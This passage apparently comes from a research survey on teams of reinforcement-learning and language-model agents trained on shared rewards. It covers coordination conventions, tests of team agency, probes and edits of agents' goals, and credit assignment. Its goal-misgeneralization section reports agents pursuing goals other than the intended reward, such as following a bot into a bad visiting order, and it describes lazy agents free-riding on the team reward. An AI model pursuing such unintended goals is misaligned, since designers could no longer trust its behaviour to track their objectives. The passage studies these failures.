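| Hanabi, 2 players | SAD, a leading method in 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Hanabi, 2 players | SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Hanabi, 2 players | SAD with Other-Play and an extra prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Hanabi, 4 players | IPPO, small entropy bonus | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| Hanabi, 4 players | IPPO, larger entropy bonus | 24.34 | 24.10 |
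| Yokai, 9 cards | IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Yokai, 9 cards | Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Overcooked V2, one layout | Ordinary self-play training | 154 | −55 |
| Overcooked V2, same layout | Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 |

Teams with almost the same self-play score can perform very differently in cross-play, which pairs agents from separately trained teams. In one such Hanabi pair, an agent used a certain color hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as an instruction to play its second card.

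Other-Play, the method that Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced, discourages such codes by changing the training objective. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabelings that leave the rules unchanged, such as swapping two card colors in Hanabi. In each training game, the partner acts under a randomly chosen relabeling $\phi$, and the agents maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\,J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\,\big]$$

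In the pet-guessing game, the relabeling swaps "on" and "off" half the time. Using the light to signal the pet then earns 10 in half the games and −10 in the rest, for an average of 0, while showing the pet always earns 7 after the penalty for showing it. Other-Play therefore learns to show the pet, which scores 3 points less in self-play than the light signal but also works with a partner trained separately by the same method.

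The designer has to know the game's symmetries, and relabeling doesn't remove every code. One Hanabi agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". In some games, Other-Play also gives agents no basis for choosing. If two strangers must pick the same card and all the cards are alike, every choice is equally good. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has the agents observe where their partner is looking and use that to agree on a card.

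Other-Play also helped with human partners. When twenty board-game players each played Hanabi with both agents, they averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Forkel and colleagues got most of the benefit in Hanabi from an existing setting, the entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their action choices random during training. After training, the agents take their most likely action. The researchers prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealized policy gradient reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, so separately trained teams would learn matching policies. They also prove that this policy treats symmetric options alike.

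However, the policy they share may be poor. If showing the pet loses 8 points instead of 3, showing it is still the best policy without a light code, with a return of 2. But a bonus large enough to remove the codes also makes Bob's guesses unreliable during training, so Alice learns to end the game for a return of 1. In Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the agents barely learned.

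Changing only the random seed between training runs is enough to produce mismatched agents, and further differences between teams may add little to the mismatch. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 11 implementations that varied details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and agents from different ones averaged 4.85. They tested only one game and one method.

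Chirra and colleagues had language models write the agents' policies as computer programs, test them in self-play and revise them. They told the models that the programs should coordinate with independently developed partners. On all six Overcooked V2 layouts, the best of these programs scored higher in cross-play than every trained baseline, and they also worked with programs from other model families. Some pairings still did worse. On one layout, for example, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play. The result shows that a team can play well without private conventions, but not that the team reward alone would produce such a team, because the models also had an explicit instruction to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and broad knowledge from their earlier training.

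A low cross-play score doesn't count against a team by any of the three standards, because both light codes are team optima and a single optimizer controlling Alice and Bob could pick either. It does show that part of the agents' skill is specific to their teammates. The Hanabi agent that scores 24 with its partner may have a policy that is almost useless with any other partner.

### The case for calling the team one agent

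If members are useful mainly to each other, it may be simplest to describe the team as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a way to test this description precisely by comparing two causal models of the same group. The detailed model includes every member's actions, how each member arrives at its policy, and how the environment produces states and rewards. The simple model replaces the members with one agent. A translation maps each change in the detailed model to a change in the simple one. The simple model is valid if both models predict the same outcomes for every change the translation covers.

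A small version of their actor-critic example shows how this works. The actor chooses between actions 0 and 1. Action $a$ leads to state 1 with probability $s_a$ and otherwise to state 0, and the two states give a reward with probabilities $r_1$ and $r_0$. The critic learns to predict the reward of each action:

$$Q(a) = (1-s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1$$

The actor picks the action with the higher $Q(a)$. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.1 and action 1 does so with probability 0.9, while the reward probabilities are $r_0 = 0.2$ and $r_1 = 0.8$. The critic's scores are 0.26 and 0.74, so the actor chooses action 1. If we swap the reward probabilities, the critic learns 0.74 and 0.26, and the actor switches to action 0.

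$Q(a)$ equals the expected reward of action $a$, so a model with a single reward-maximizing agent predicts the pair's choice whatever these probabilities are.

The match depends on the critic continuing to learn. If we freeze the critic before swapping the rewards, the actor keeps choosing action 1, and the single-agent model's prediction is wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove more generally that a group isn't a non-trivial agent if its members' policies don't respond to changes in the mechanisms around them, provided that the single-agent model keeps all the information the group acts on. A deployed team with fixed weights meets this condition, so by this definition it can't be a non-trivial agent on its own, however well it plays. The candidate for agency has to be the team together with its training process.

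A shared reward doesn't guarantee that this larger system can be modeled as a single agent. In another example from the paper, two agents earn 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If each gives its best response to the other, they can settle on a reward of either 1 or 2. A single agent would always choose the actions that earn 2.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that the model succeeds if each agent chooses as though its partner will adapt to the choice. Each agent then picks the action with the best possible result, so both choose 1. This works only when a single joint action is best or the agents break ties consistently. In the game that rewards different choices, either action could earn 1 point, so two such agents can still pick the same one and earn nothing.

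The climbing game shows that a single-agent model can be right for some payoff changes and wrong for others. Suppose the 11 is replaced with a payoff $x$, and the agents begin at random and then take turns giving best responses. If $x$ is below 7, the best joint action is worth 7, and the team reaches it. If $x$ is above 41, action A has the highest average payoff for both agents from the start, so they choose it and receive $x$. In both ranges the team does what a single optimizer would. When $x$ is 11 or 20, the single-agent model predicts $x$, but the team stops at 7. Whether this team counts as one agent therefore depends on which payoffs we include in the test.

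The test can also be applied approximately, since exact agreement is a lot to require of trained networks. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the outcome by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this made the prediction error 89% smaller when the median vote decided, but 9% larger when a randomly chosen citizen decided. How well a country could be described as one agent therefore depended on how its citizens' votes were combined.

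Applying the approximate test to a trained team would take several steps:

1. Choose a range of changes to the rewards or the rules, such as new payoffs in Fetch or a different map.
2. Retrain the team after each change, several times, because different runs may end at different equilibria.
3. Build a single-agent model that chooses one policy for the whole team but respects each member's limited view. Otherwise, the test would penalize the team for lacking information.
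4. Fit the model on some of the changes, and measure how well it predicts the team's behavior after the others.

One run in the Yokai experiments by Wolski and colleagues took up to nine hours on a graphics processor, so retraining with eight runs for each of 20 changes would take up to 1,440 hours. Computing the team optimum for the single-agent model is also infeasible in most games of that size. To reduce the computation, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating whole trained policies as the moves in a smaller game and analyzing that game instead.

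They also suggest relaxing the definition of rational, for example to require only a local optimum. The climbing team that stops at 7 would then count as a single agent that improves its plan in small steps. But this weaker description predicts less, because it allows the team to end at either 7 or 11.

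## Do individual agents represent the team's goal?

Agents trained on a team reward often represent facts about their teammates, and the hidden states of one large system also contained information about whether the team would win. There is much less evidence that such agents choose actions because of how those actions affect team return. A team can be accurately described as a single optimizer whether or not its members choose actions this way, because that description covers only their combined behavior.

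### Three things a network might contain

A Fetch player's network might contain any of the following:

- **Facts about the teammate**, such as whether it has the item or where it is heading.
- **A prediction of team return**, such as 40 more points by the end of the episode.
- **Team return as the aim of its choices.** The network estimates how each action would affect team return, and these estimates determine what the player does.

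An agent can represent facts about the task without predicting the team's reward. To step aside for a partner carrying an item, for example, it has to recognize that the partner is carrying something, but it doesn't need to know how much reward a delivery earns. An agent can also predict the team's reward without aiming to increase it, just as a spectator can forecast the score of a match without influencing it.

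Some training methods build in more of this than others. An independent Q-learner comes closest to aiming at team return, because its network outputs an estimate of that return for each action and the agent takes the action with the highest one. But the estimates are stored averages from training, and they stay the same if a delivery later becomes worthless. VDN agents and the actors in COMA and MAPPO have no such built-in estimate. (If an actor shares layers with its critic, training the critic can still put information about the return into layers that the actor uses.)

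An actor might also develop such an estimate without being designed to. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) therefore defines internally represented goals broadly, to include explicitly learned reward models and any implicit representations that play a similar role.

### Why the training reward leaves the goal open

During training, the team reward changes how likely a player is to take each action, but it isn't an input to the player's network. Two networks that give the same action probabilities in every training situation earn the same expected return, whatever they compute internally.

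*CoinRun* (2023) gives a formal version of the problem. Let $R$ be the reward that designers intend and $R'$ some other reward. An agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent acts like a maximizer of both $R$ and $R'$ in training, but only of $R'$ in new environments. In Fetch, $R$ could be the team's points and $R'$ the number of items the player itself delivers. On an open map with a partner that alternates, both rewards favor the same moves.

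Single-agent experiments have shown that an agent can learn a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but went to the wrong place. Because it had kept its skills, this was different from an ordinary failure to cope with new surroundings.

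*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting locations in the right order and trained alongside a bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot and then repeat the order from memory once the bot had gone. When the researchers paired it with a bot that visited the locations in the worst possible order, the agent followed that bot too and did far worse than an agent acting at random. It could have noticed the mistake, because its observations included its past rewards. Showing an agent its rewards is therefore not enough to make it pursue them.

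Every unfamiliar partner changes an agent's environment, so the agent can end up pursuing a goal that differs from the training reward even if the map and the rules stay the same.

### Reading a teammate's target

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash et al., 2018) looked for information about teammates in agents' hidden states. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, and shared a reward that penalized collisions and landmarks with no agent nearby. The agents trained with MADDPG, an actor-critic method with centralized critics. Each agent's network had two hidden layers and no memory. Its input was 14 numbers giving the agent's position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and teammates.

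After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded another 4,000. For each of the 25 steps in an episode, they trained a linear probe to predict which landmark an agent's teammate would be covering at the end. Probes of the first hidden layer were right 50% to 70% of the time on held-out episodes, compared with 33% by chance, and beat chance even at the first step. Probes of the second hidden layer did worse, and the agent's actions contained almost no information about its teammates' targets.

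In an agent without memory, a hidden layer can't contain more information than the observation it is computed from, but it can make that information easier to extract. The paper's introduction states that a linear probe could not recover the targets from the observations, but the results section reports only that predictions from the first hidden layer were numerically better than those from the observations.

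The probe may succeed even if the agent doesn't model its teammate's intentions. The landmark nearest to a teammate is a good guess at its target, but finding it requires comparing distances, which a linear probe can't calculate from coordinates. If the hidden layer computes something like those distances to avoid collisions, the probe can use them to predict where the teammate will finish.

These probes worked on agents trained with a modification that shuffled their order in every episode. Agents trained with the standard method developed favorite landmarks. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict the agent's target without using the hidden state.

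Matiisen and colleagues also used the favorites in a behavioral test. They replaced two of the agents with "Sheldon" agents, each of which goes straight to its own fixed landmark, leaving one free. When landmark 3 was free, agent 3 and its new partners covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes, compared with 48% for the original team. When landmark 1 or 2 was free, they succeeded in only 5% and 2% of episodes, respectively.

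Agent 3 could see its partners and all the landmarks. It would have gone to the free landmark if it had aimed at the team reward, understood that its partners would stay put, and had the skill to act on that. It must have lacked at least one of these, but we can't tell which from the success rates. Agents trained with shuffling did about as well with the Sheldon agents as with one another, so the failure came from how the team trained and not from the shared reward alone.

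### When it pays to know the partner

Agents are more likely to represent a partner's abilities when they can use that information to earn more reward. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with memory to cook in Overcooked alongside many partners with fixed policies. Some partners were faster at preparing ingredients and others at serving soup. The agent couldn't see these speeds directly, but it had an extra action it could use to assign its partner one of the two jobs.

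The agent was trained only on the shared reward for soup, with no separate task of predicting its partner's speed. Linear probes could still recover the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, they did no better than probes trained on random data, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. They were most accurate on agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs, and much less accurate on agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but had no control over their partners' work.

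The agents that could assign jobs also gave each partner more time on the job that partner did faster, even with partners they hadn't trained with, which is evidence that they used information about speed. The comparison between probes is a little harder to interpret, because an agent that assigns jobs by speed may also store the assignments, and a probe could partly infer the speeds from those.

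A rule like "give the partner the job it finishes sooner" would be enough to produce this behavior, so the agent doesn't need to predict how many soups the team will deliver.

### What OpenAI Five's hidden states contained

OpenAI's Dota 2 team is the clearest example of agents whose hidden states contain information about the team's success. Each of its five characters was controlled by its own copy of a network with memory. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small additional networks to predict future events from this memory, including kills, arrivals at places on the map, the destruction of buildings and the result of the game. These additional networks were nonlinear, so they could do more of the computation themselves than linear probes could.

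Games lasted about 40 minutes, but training used 34-second slices, which usually ended before the event to be predicted. If the outcome was not yet known at the end of a slice, the researchers used the same approach as Q-learning and took the decoder's own prediction at that point as the label for the earlier steps.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games of OpenAI Five against itself. Predictions of the team's own objectives were most accurate about 10,000 versions into training, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until version 56,000. The researchers interpret the results as evidence that the agents planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, for example, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out.

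An experienced spectator could often predict an attack from the characters' positions, which the memory also reflects. The paper does not compare its results with those of a decoder that sees only the current state of the game, so it is hard to tell how much of the prediction relied on a plan stored in the memory.

Training put some information about winning directly into the agents' main network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that errors in predicting victory also adjusted this network, though with a very small weight. Errors in the other predictions did not adjust it. Those predictions concerned each character's own part, such as whether it would help destroy a certain tower. Before some attacks, they rose together for four or even all five characters, while before others they stayed low for one or two characters who turned out to be busy elsewhere.

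OpenAI used the predicted chance of winning to choose characters, in a program separate from the agents. The program calculated this chance for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups and chose characters to maximize the team's chance against the opponent's best replies. It aims at winning in the full sense, because its choices depend on the estimate. Neither paper tests whether the agents' moves during the game also depended on the estimate.

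### From readable information to use

A probe shows that information is present in an agent's network, but the agent may not use it. To show that it does, researchers must change the information inside the network and see whether the agent behaves differently. Language-model agents can also explain their choices in words, but the reasons they give, like the information a probe detects, may not have affected the action.

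*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether a single agent uses the plans that probes can read from its activations. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers first trained probes to read the agent's planned routes. They then added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to represent a longer route, and the agent tended to take it. As a control, they used directions of similar size from random probes. The agent therefore used the plan that the probes read.

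A failed edit is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a version of the grid in which the agent or its goal had moved. Replacing them in one layer never changed the chosen action in 456 runs, while replacing them in all layers always did. The one-layer edits may have failed because the information is spread over many layers. But replacing every layer is close to replacing the input, so the success of that edit reveals little about how the model uses the goal.

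*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes narrower edits to a model's attention heads, the components that pick out relevant parts of the text. One edit changes what a head looks for, and another changes what it finds. Such edits might separate an agent's aim from its beliefs about the situation.

In a team, changing one agent's action also changes what its teammates see and do next. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore removes information from a model's internal state and reruns the rest of the interaction, instead of measuring only the next action.

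### Editing what an agent believes about its teammate

*Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, by Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, and Niko Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), provide the most direct tests on cooperative agents. Each agent first estimates a fixed list of concepts, such as its teammate's position, which way the teammate faces and whether it is holding soup. Training combines PPO with a penalty for inaccurate estimates. The agent chooses its actions from these estimates alone, so researchers can change one estimate and observe the effect.

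In one cooking game, each side of the kitchen had all the necessary supplies, so the agents could cook either together or separately. One trained pair divided the work, with one agent fetching tomatoes while the other served. When the researchers replaced each agent's estimates about its teammate, the team's reward collapsed. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side, and the same change had no effect.

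The researchers changed one estimate at a time and found that the cooperating agents relied almost entirely on which way the teammate was facing. Replacement values taken from normal play had the same effect, so the agents weren't just reacting to a strange input. New agents trained without the estimate of the teammate's direction relied instead on whether the teammate had soup.

The thesis uses a similar edit to find lazy agents. If both agents are working, replacing an agent's estimates about itself greatly lowers the team's reward. If one agent never moves, replacing its estimates changes nothing. The thesis concludes that an agent is lazy if replacing its estimates about itself doesn't lower the team's reward. This test can mislabel agents that follow a schedule. Some of the StarCraft agents trained by Ellis and colleagues saw only the time step and their ID number but still helped win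 battles.

These experiments show that agents use facts about their teammates. The concepts don't include team return. The part of the network that chooses actions could calculate it from the concepts, but agents can cooperate successfully without doing so.

### What recent methods add

Most work on understanding cooperative agents still doesn't address their goals. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call interpretability "anecdotal" in this field. They propose editing the activations of trained agents but don't test this method.

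Several newer methods deliberately build shared or global information into agents' representations. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains agents' concepts so that together they can reconstruct the full state of the game. Finding global information in those concepts shows that the extra objective worked, but it is little evidence of what a team reward produces by itself. *Multi-Agent Cooperation via Unsupervised Learning of Joint Intentions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each group of agents a shared code, selected by a higher-level policy, and trains the members to respond to it. Each code stands for a change in the group's surroundings, so the members share a plan but not necessarily an estimate of team return.

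Other methods explain single actions. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains StarCraft agents' contributions in terms of features such as their own health and their distance from enemies. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures, without using the reward, how much one agent's action changes its teammates' certainty about what to do. An action can help teammates decide even if the agent didn't choose it for that reason.

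Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, looked for teams in the statistical links between agents' hidden states. They trained 12 agents in three groups of four and rewarded them for choosing the same action as the rest of their group. Partway through training, two agents swapped groups and the rewards changed to match. Team reward dipped and then recovered. The links between hidden states came to match the new groups in all five runs.

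The inputs can explain this result even if the agents don't represent their new team. All members of a group received the same target signal. The networks had no memory and the agents didn't observe one another, so each hidden state depended only on the agent's own input. Two hidden states therefore can't share more information than the two inputs do. In the paper's own control experiment, agents that had trained separately to imitate the same rule showed clear groups when they received the same inputs, but none when they received independent ones.

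### A decisive test on Fetch

Suppose two players have finished training on Fetch, and the designer then raises the reward for player 1's deliveries from 5 points to 50. If player 2 aims to maximize the team's return, it should now give way to player 1 whenever doing so increases that return.

On an open map, giving way altogether would not help. If the walk between the two points takes $d$ steps, alternating players earn $53 + 8 = 61$ points every $2d$ steps, while player 1 alone earns 53. A player 2 that keeps carrying items is doing the right thing, so the test needs a situation in which the best behavior changes:

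- **A race for the last item.** Both players stand beside the pick-up point with time for only one delivery. The team earns 53 if player 1 takes the item and 8 if player 2 does. Before the change, it earned 8 either way.
- **A narrow corridor.** Getting past each other adds $x$ steps to every round of two deliveries. With the original rewards, sharing the work is better than leaving it to one player if $x$ is less than $2d$. With the new ones, player 1 should work alone if $x$ is more than about $0.3d$. Between these limits, the best plan changes from sharing to standing aside.

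Changing the reward without retraining the players or telling them can't show which goal player 2 has, because player 2 can't detect the change and acts as before whatever its goal is.

Retraining both players on the new reward doesn't distinguish between goals either. If training finds the better plan, player 2 learns to give way, but the updates may only have replaced one habit with another. A player that adapts quickly might have a separate estimate of what deliveries are worth, but learning speed depends on too many other things to be good evidence of this.

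The informative version tells the players about the change without retraining them, so they must already have learned what the message means. Throughout training, the designer would show both players the current value of each player's deliveries and vary those values between episodes. Some training maps would need corridors, because on open maps the players could ignore these values and still do well. The races would appear only in the test.

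Player 2 might then learn the simple rule of leaving items to whoever earns more for them. A second race can reveal this rule by starting player 1 too far away to reach the item before time runs out. The team earns 8 if player 2 takes the item and nothing otherwise.

| What guides player 2 | Player 1 is beside the item | Player 1 is too far away |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of taking any item within reach | Takes it | Takes it |
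| The number of its own deliveries | Takes it | Takes it |
| A rule of yielding to the more valuable carrier | Gives way | Gives way |
| Team return | Gives way | Takes it |

Player 2 would also need to know the time left and its partner's position, since Fetch players normally see only a few squares. Otherwise, a wrong choice might result from missing information. Player 2 would also need reason to expect player 1 to take the item, because a player that aims at team return should take the item itself if its partner is likely to hesitate.

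An agent could still pass both races by following a more complicated rule that happens to fit them. Combining the races with an edit to the network would give stronger evidence. The researchers would look in the network for player 2's estimate of what the team will earn if player 2 gives way, lower that estimate, and replay the rest of the episode. If player 2 aims at team return, it should now take the item. An edit of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect.

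None of the probe, concept or editing studies above runs this test on a team trained with a shared reward. OpenAI briefly used part of this setup early in the training of its Dota 2 team, when it varied "team spirit", the setting for how far agents share their rewards, and showed the agents its current value. It soon stopped because this didn't seem to help, and the paper doesn't report whether the agents behaved less selfishly when the value was high. The experiment with Sheldon agents comes closest to the race. It changed which action would help the team, in a way that the trained agent could see, but it did so by changing the partners rather than the reward.

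## What does a shared reward teach teams of language models?

Training on a shared reward has taught language models to divide work, check one another's results and finish long tasks sooner. There is much less evidence that it has taught any agent to aim for the team's result. In the fullest test so far, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained organizations of up to nine agents on one collective return. The agents offered one another help more often as training went on, but in a game outside training they became less willing to take a risk that would benefit the group.

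### Goals in words, and one network for every role

A Fetch player can learn that deliveries are worth making only from the score. A language model reads the task in its prompt, and its earlier training lets it make a fair attempt before earning any reward. Reinforcement learning then makes some of its existing behaviors more likely. Because the goal is in the prompt, a designer can also change the goal without retraining the model.

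Language-model agents can also share what they know by sending messages that become part of their teammates' input, though this takes time and additional text.

One network often plays every role. Agent $k$ draws each token from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_k)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $c_k$ is the agent's context (its instructions, the messages it has received and its work so far). This is parameter sharing with a role label written in words. A "tester" has a narrow role only because of its context, and the same network would act as the chief if given the chief's context. Asking whether the tester has learned the team's goal therefore means asking what the network does when its instructions call it a tester.

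Most of these teams train with GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no critic. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stronger Together* that this grouping fails inside a team because prompts differ by role and turn. By the second turn, each prompt contains what the first agent wrote, so the attempts no longer share a prompt. Designers can avoid the problem by comparing only complete attempts by the whole team and giving every agent in an attempt the same advantage.

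### Lazy partners and credit for messages

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) illustrates a familiar problem with shared rewards. It considers a Thinker that proposes reasoning and a Solver that writes the answer. Under a shared final reward, both get the same signal even when one contributes little or does harm.

The lazy reasoning agent that Zhang and colleagues found in ReMA is an example of this. It surprised them because ReMA's agents take turns, and an empty message leaves the next agent with less to work from. They attribute the laziness partly to ReMA's division by the number of turns, which they argue favors short conversations whether they succeed or fail.

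The argument holds only for successful conversations. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one both fail with an advantage of −1, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one, so training discourages the short one's turns more strongly. Dividing by the number of turns should therefore encourage laziness mainly on problems that one agent can solve alone, where lazy conversations often succeed.

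Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and gives each message credit for its influence, measured by how much deleting it changes the probability of the next message, averaged over similar messages in other attempts. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier output and start again, and rewards it when that helps. Dr. MAMR scored 78.4 on MATH500, compared with 74.4 for ordinary ReMA and 75.6 for ReMA with its agents told not to give trivial responses. However, a wrong message can change what comes next as much as a right one, so influence isn't the same as contribution.

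Other methods estimate an agent's contribution by changing what it wrote. In the Thinker–Solver pair, the counterfactual method removes the Thinker's text and has the Solver answer without it. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses the fact that when a team communicates through text, the record of the conversation contains everything the next agent will see. Researchers can therefore go back to any message, replace it and run the team again from there, which Foerster and colleagues could not do with StarCraft. Deshmukh and colleagues, whose COSAC fits a model of the reward instead, note that each rerun requires another evaluation of the reward.

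Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that the main results about credit carry over to teams of language models. One of these results is that a baseline that ignores the agent's own output can help only by reducing noise. Rewarding only the agent whose answer the system selects is biased, because when two agents' answers are equally good, one of them gains by being selected more often but the team gains nothing. In a preregistered training experiment with nine agents, those trained on a contribution signal learned faster than those trained on the shared reward ($p = 7.5 \times 10^{-5}$) and tolerated twice the learning rate.

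Credit can also take the form of words. In *LangMARL* by Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), the network's weights never change, and each agent's policy is a written set of instructions. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play several episodes, each following its own instructions.
2. A central critic, itself a language model, reads each full record and writes how every agent helped or hurt the result.
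3. Another model turns each comment into a suggested change to that agent's instructions.
4. The suggestions from different episodes are merged, and a model rewrites the instructions.

After five rounds, the method scored higher than seven other prompting methods in all 12 test settings. On an Overcooked layout that forces two chefs to cooperate, it scored 148.9, compared with 138.5 for the best alternative, which reflects on the outcome without dividing credit. With 20 agents pushing a ball along, it scored 22.9 against 14.3. The methods differ in more than how they handle credit, so some of the gain may come from other differences.

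Unlike a trained network, a LangMARL agent stores what it learns in instructions that anyone can read. But the credit each agent gets is only as accurate as the critic's judgment. In COMA, errors in the counterfactual baseline cancel out on average, while a language critic that blames the wrong agent can write its mistake directly into that agent's instructions.

### Training only the orchestrator

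Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 uses an orchestrator to split a task among as many as 100 subagents, and avoids dividing credit among them. According to Zarov and colleagues, Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the subagents' weights because it considered credit among them ambiguous and joint training unstable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator among the systems it covers, and reports that the next version, K2.6, raised the limit to 300 subagents.

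Because the subagents are frozen, the orchestrator can treat their replies like the output of any other tool. Its environment doesn't shift as it would if the subagents were learning too, so the problem becomes ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. Only the orchestrator learns from the team's result, and it learns how to delegate. Kimi K2.5 is therefore another case in which a team can get better at its objective although most of its members never train on it.

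### Avalon-M1: one advantage for every token

By contrast, Zarov and colleagues trained every agent on the team's undivided result, a method they call reinforcement learning from collective rewards. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on 38,374 examples produced by another model, GLM-5.2.

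Each attempt at a task begins with a chief agent, the "CEO", which reads the task, plans an organization and hires up to eight specialists, writing a role description for each. The agents share a file system and a message board. They can also send private messages and read the full record of what each teammate has seen and written. The attempt ends when the environment stops it, the chief gives a final answer, or the deadline passes.

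The collective return of attempt $i$ is the undiscounted sum of everything its agents earned:

$$R_i = \sum_{\text{agents } k}\;\sum_{\text{tokens } t} r_{i,k,t}$$

Here $r_{i,k,t}$ is the reward that arrives at token $t$ of agent $k$'s record. For most tasks, training compares 16 attempts:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}$$

Training then applies the same advantage $A_i$ to every token that any agent generated in attempt $i$. If four attempts earned rewards of 10, 6, 6 and 2, their advantages would be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training would make everything the agents wrote in the best attempt more likely, including the messages of a specialist that contributed nothing.

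The reward also includes small penalties for malformed and failing tool calls. An organization loses points if it hires fewer specialists than its budget allows, so the amount of hiring is poor evidence of what the agents worked out for themselves. For tasks about increasing wealth, Zarov and colleagues replaced the advantage with one that makes agents more averse to large losses.

The deadline gives agents a reason to work in parallel. If the task rewards partial progress, such as the share of tests a program passes, an organization that gets more done in time earns a higher shared reward. Without a deadline, it would get the same reward for the same result even if it took ten times as long. The time limit rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end, and in a typical step 35% to 50% of attempts reached it.

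Training lasted 200 steps and covered 147 environments, including software projects, finance, science and games. The batch grew from 200 groups of 16 attempts to as many as 900 groups, or 14,400 attempts per step. As with MAPPO, large batches helped average out the noise in the shared reward. Zarov and colleagues say their batches were still smaller than ideal, and doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

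### How much of the gain comes from working together?

The average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% at step 200. This average covers four settings, in which an agent works alone or with two, four or eight hires, so the rise reflects better individual work as well as better teamwork.

Comparing the finished model's scores in different settings is more informative. With eight hires, it scored higher than it did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. But an organization also generates far more text than a single agent, so Zarov and colleagues ran two more comparisons on 14 benchmarks. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the organization. In the other, eight agents worked separately and the same model picked one of their answers. The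 table gives the scores, in percent, for six of the benchmarks and the average over all 14.

| Benchmark | One agent | Eight hires | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
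| Hard web searches (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

The single agent with extra tokens recovered about four fifths of the organization's gain on the 11 benchmarks where the organization beat the ordinary single agent. Counting only those benchmarks favors the organization, and over all 14 the share is about nine tenths. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore comes from using more computation, which a single agent can also do.

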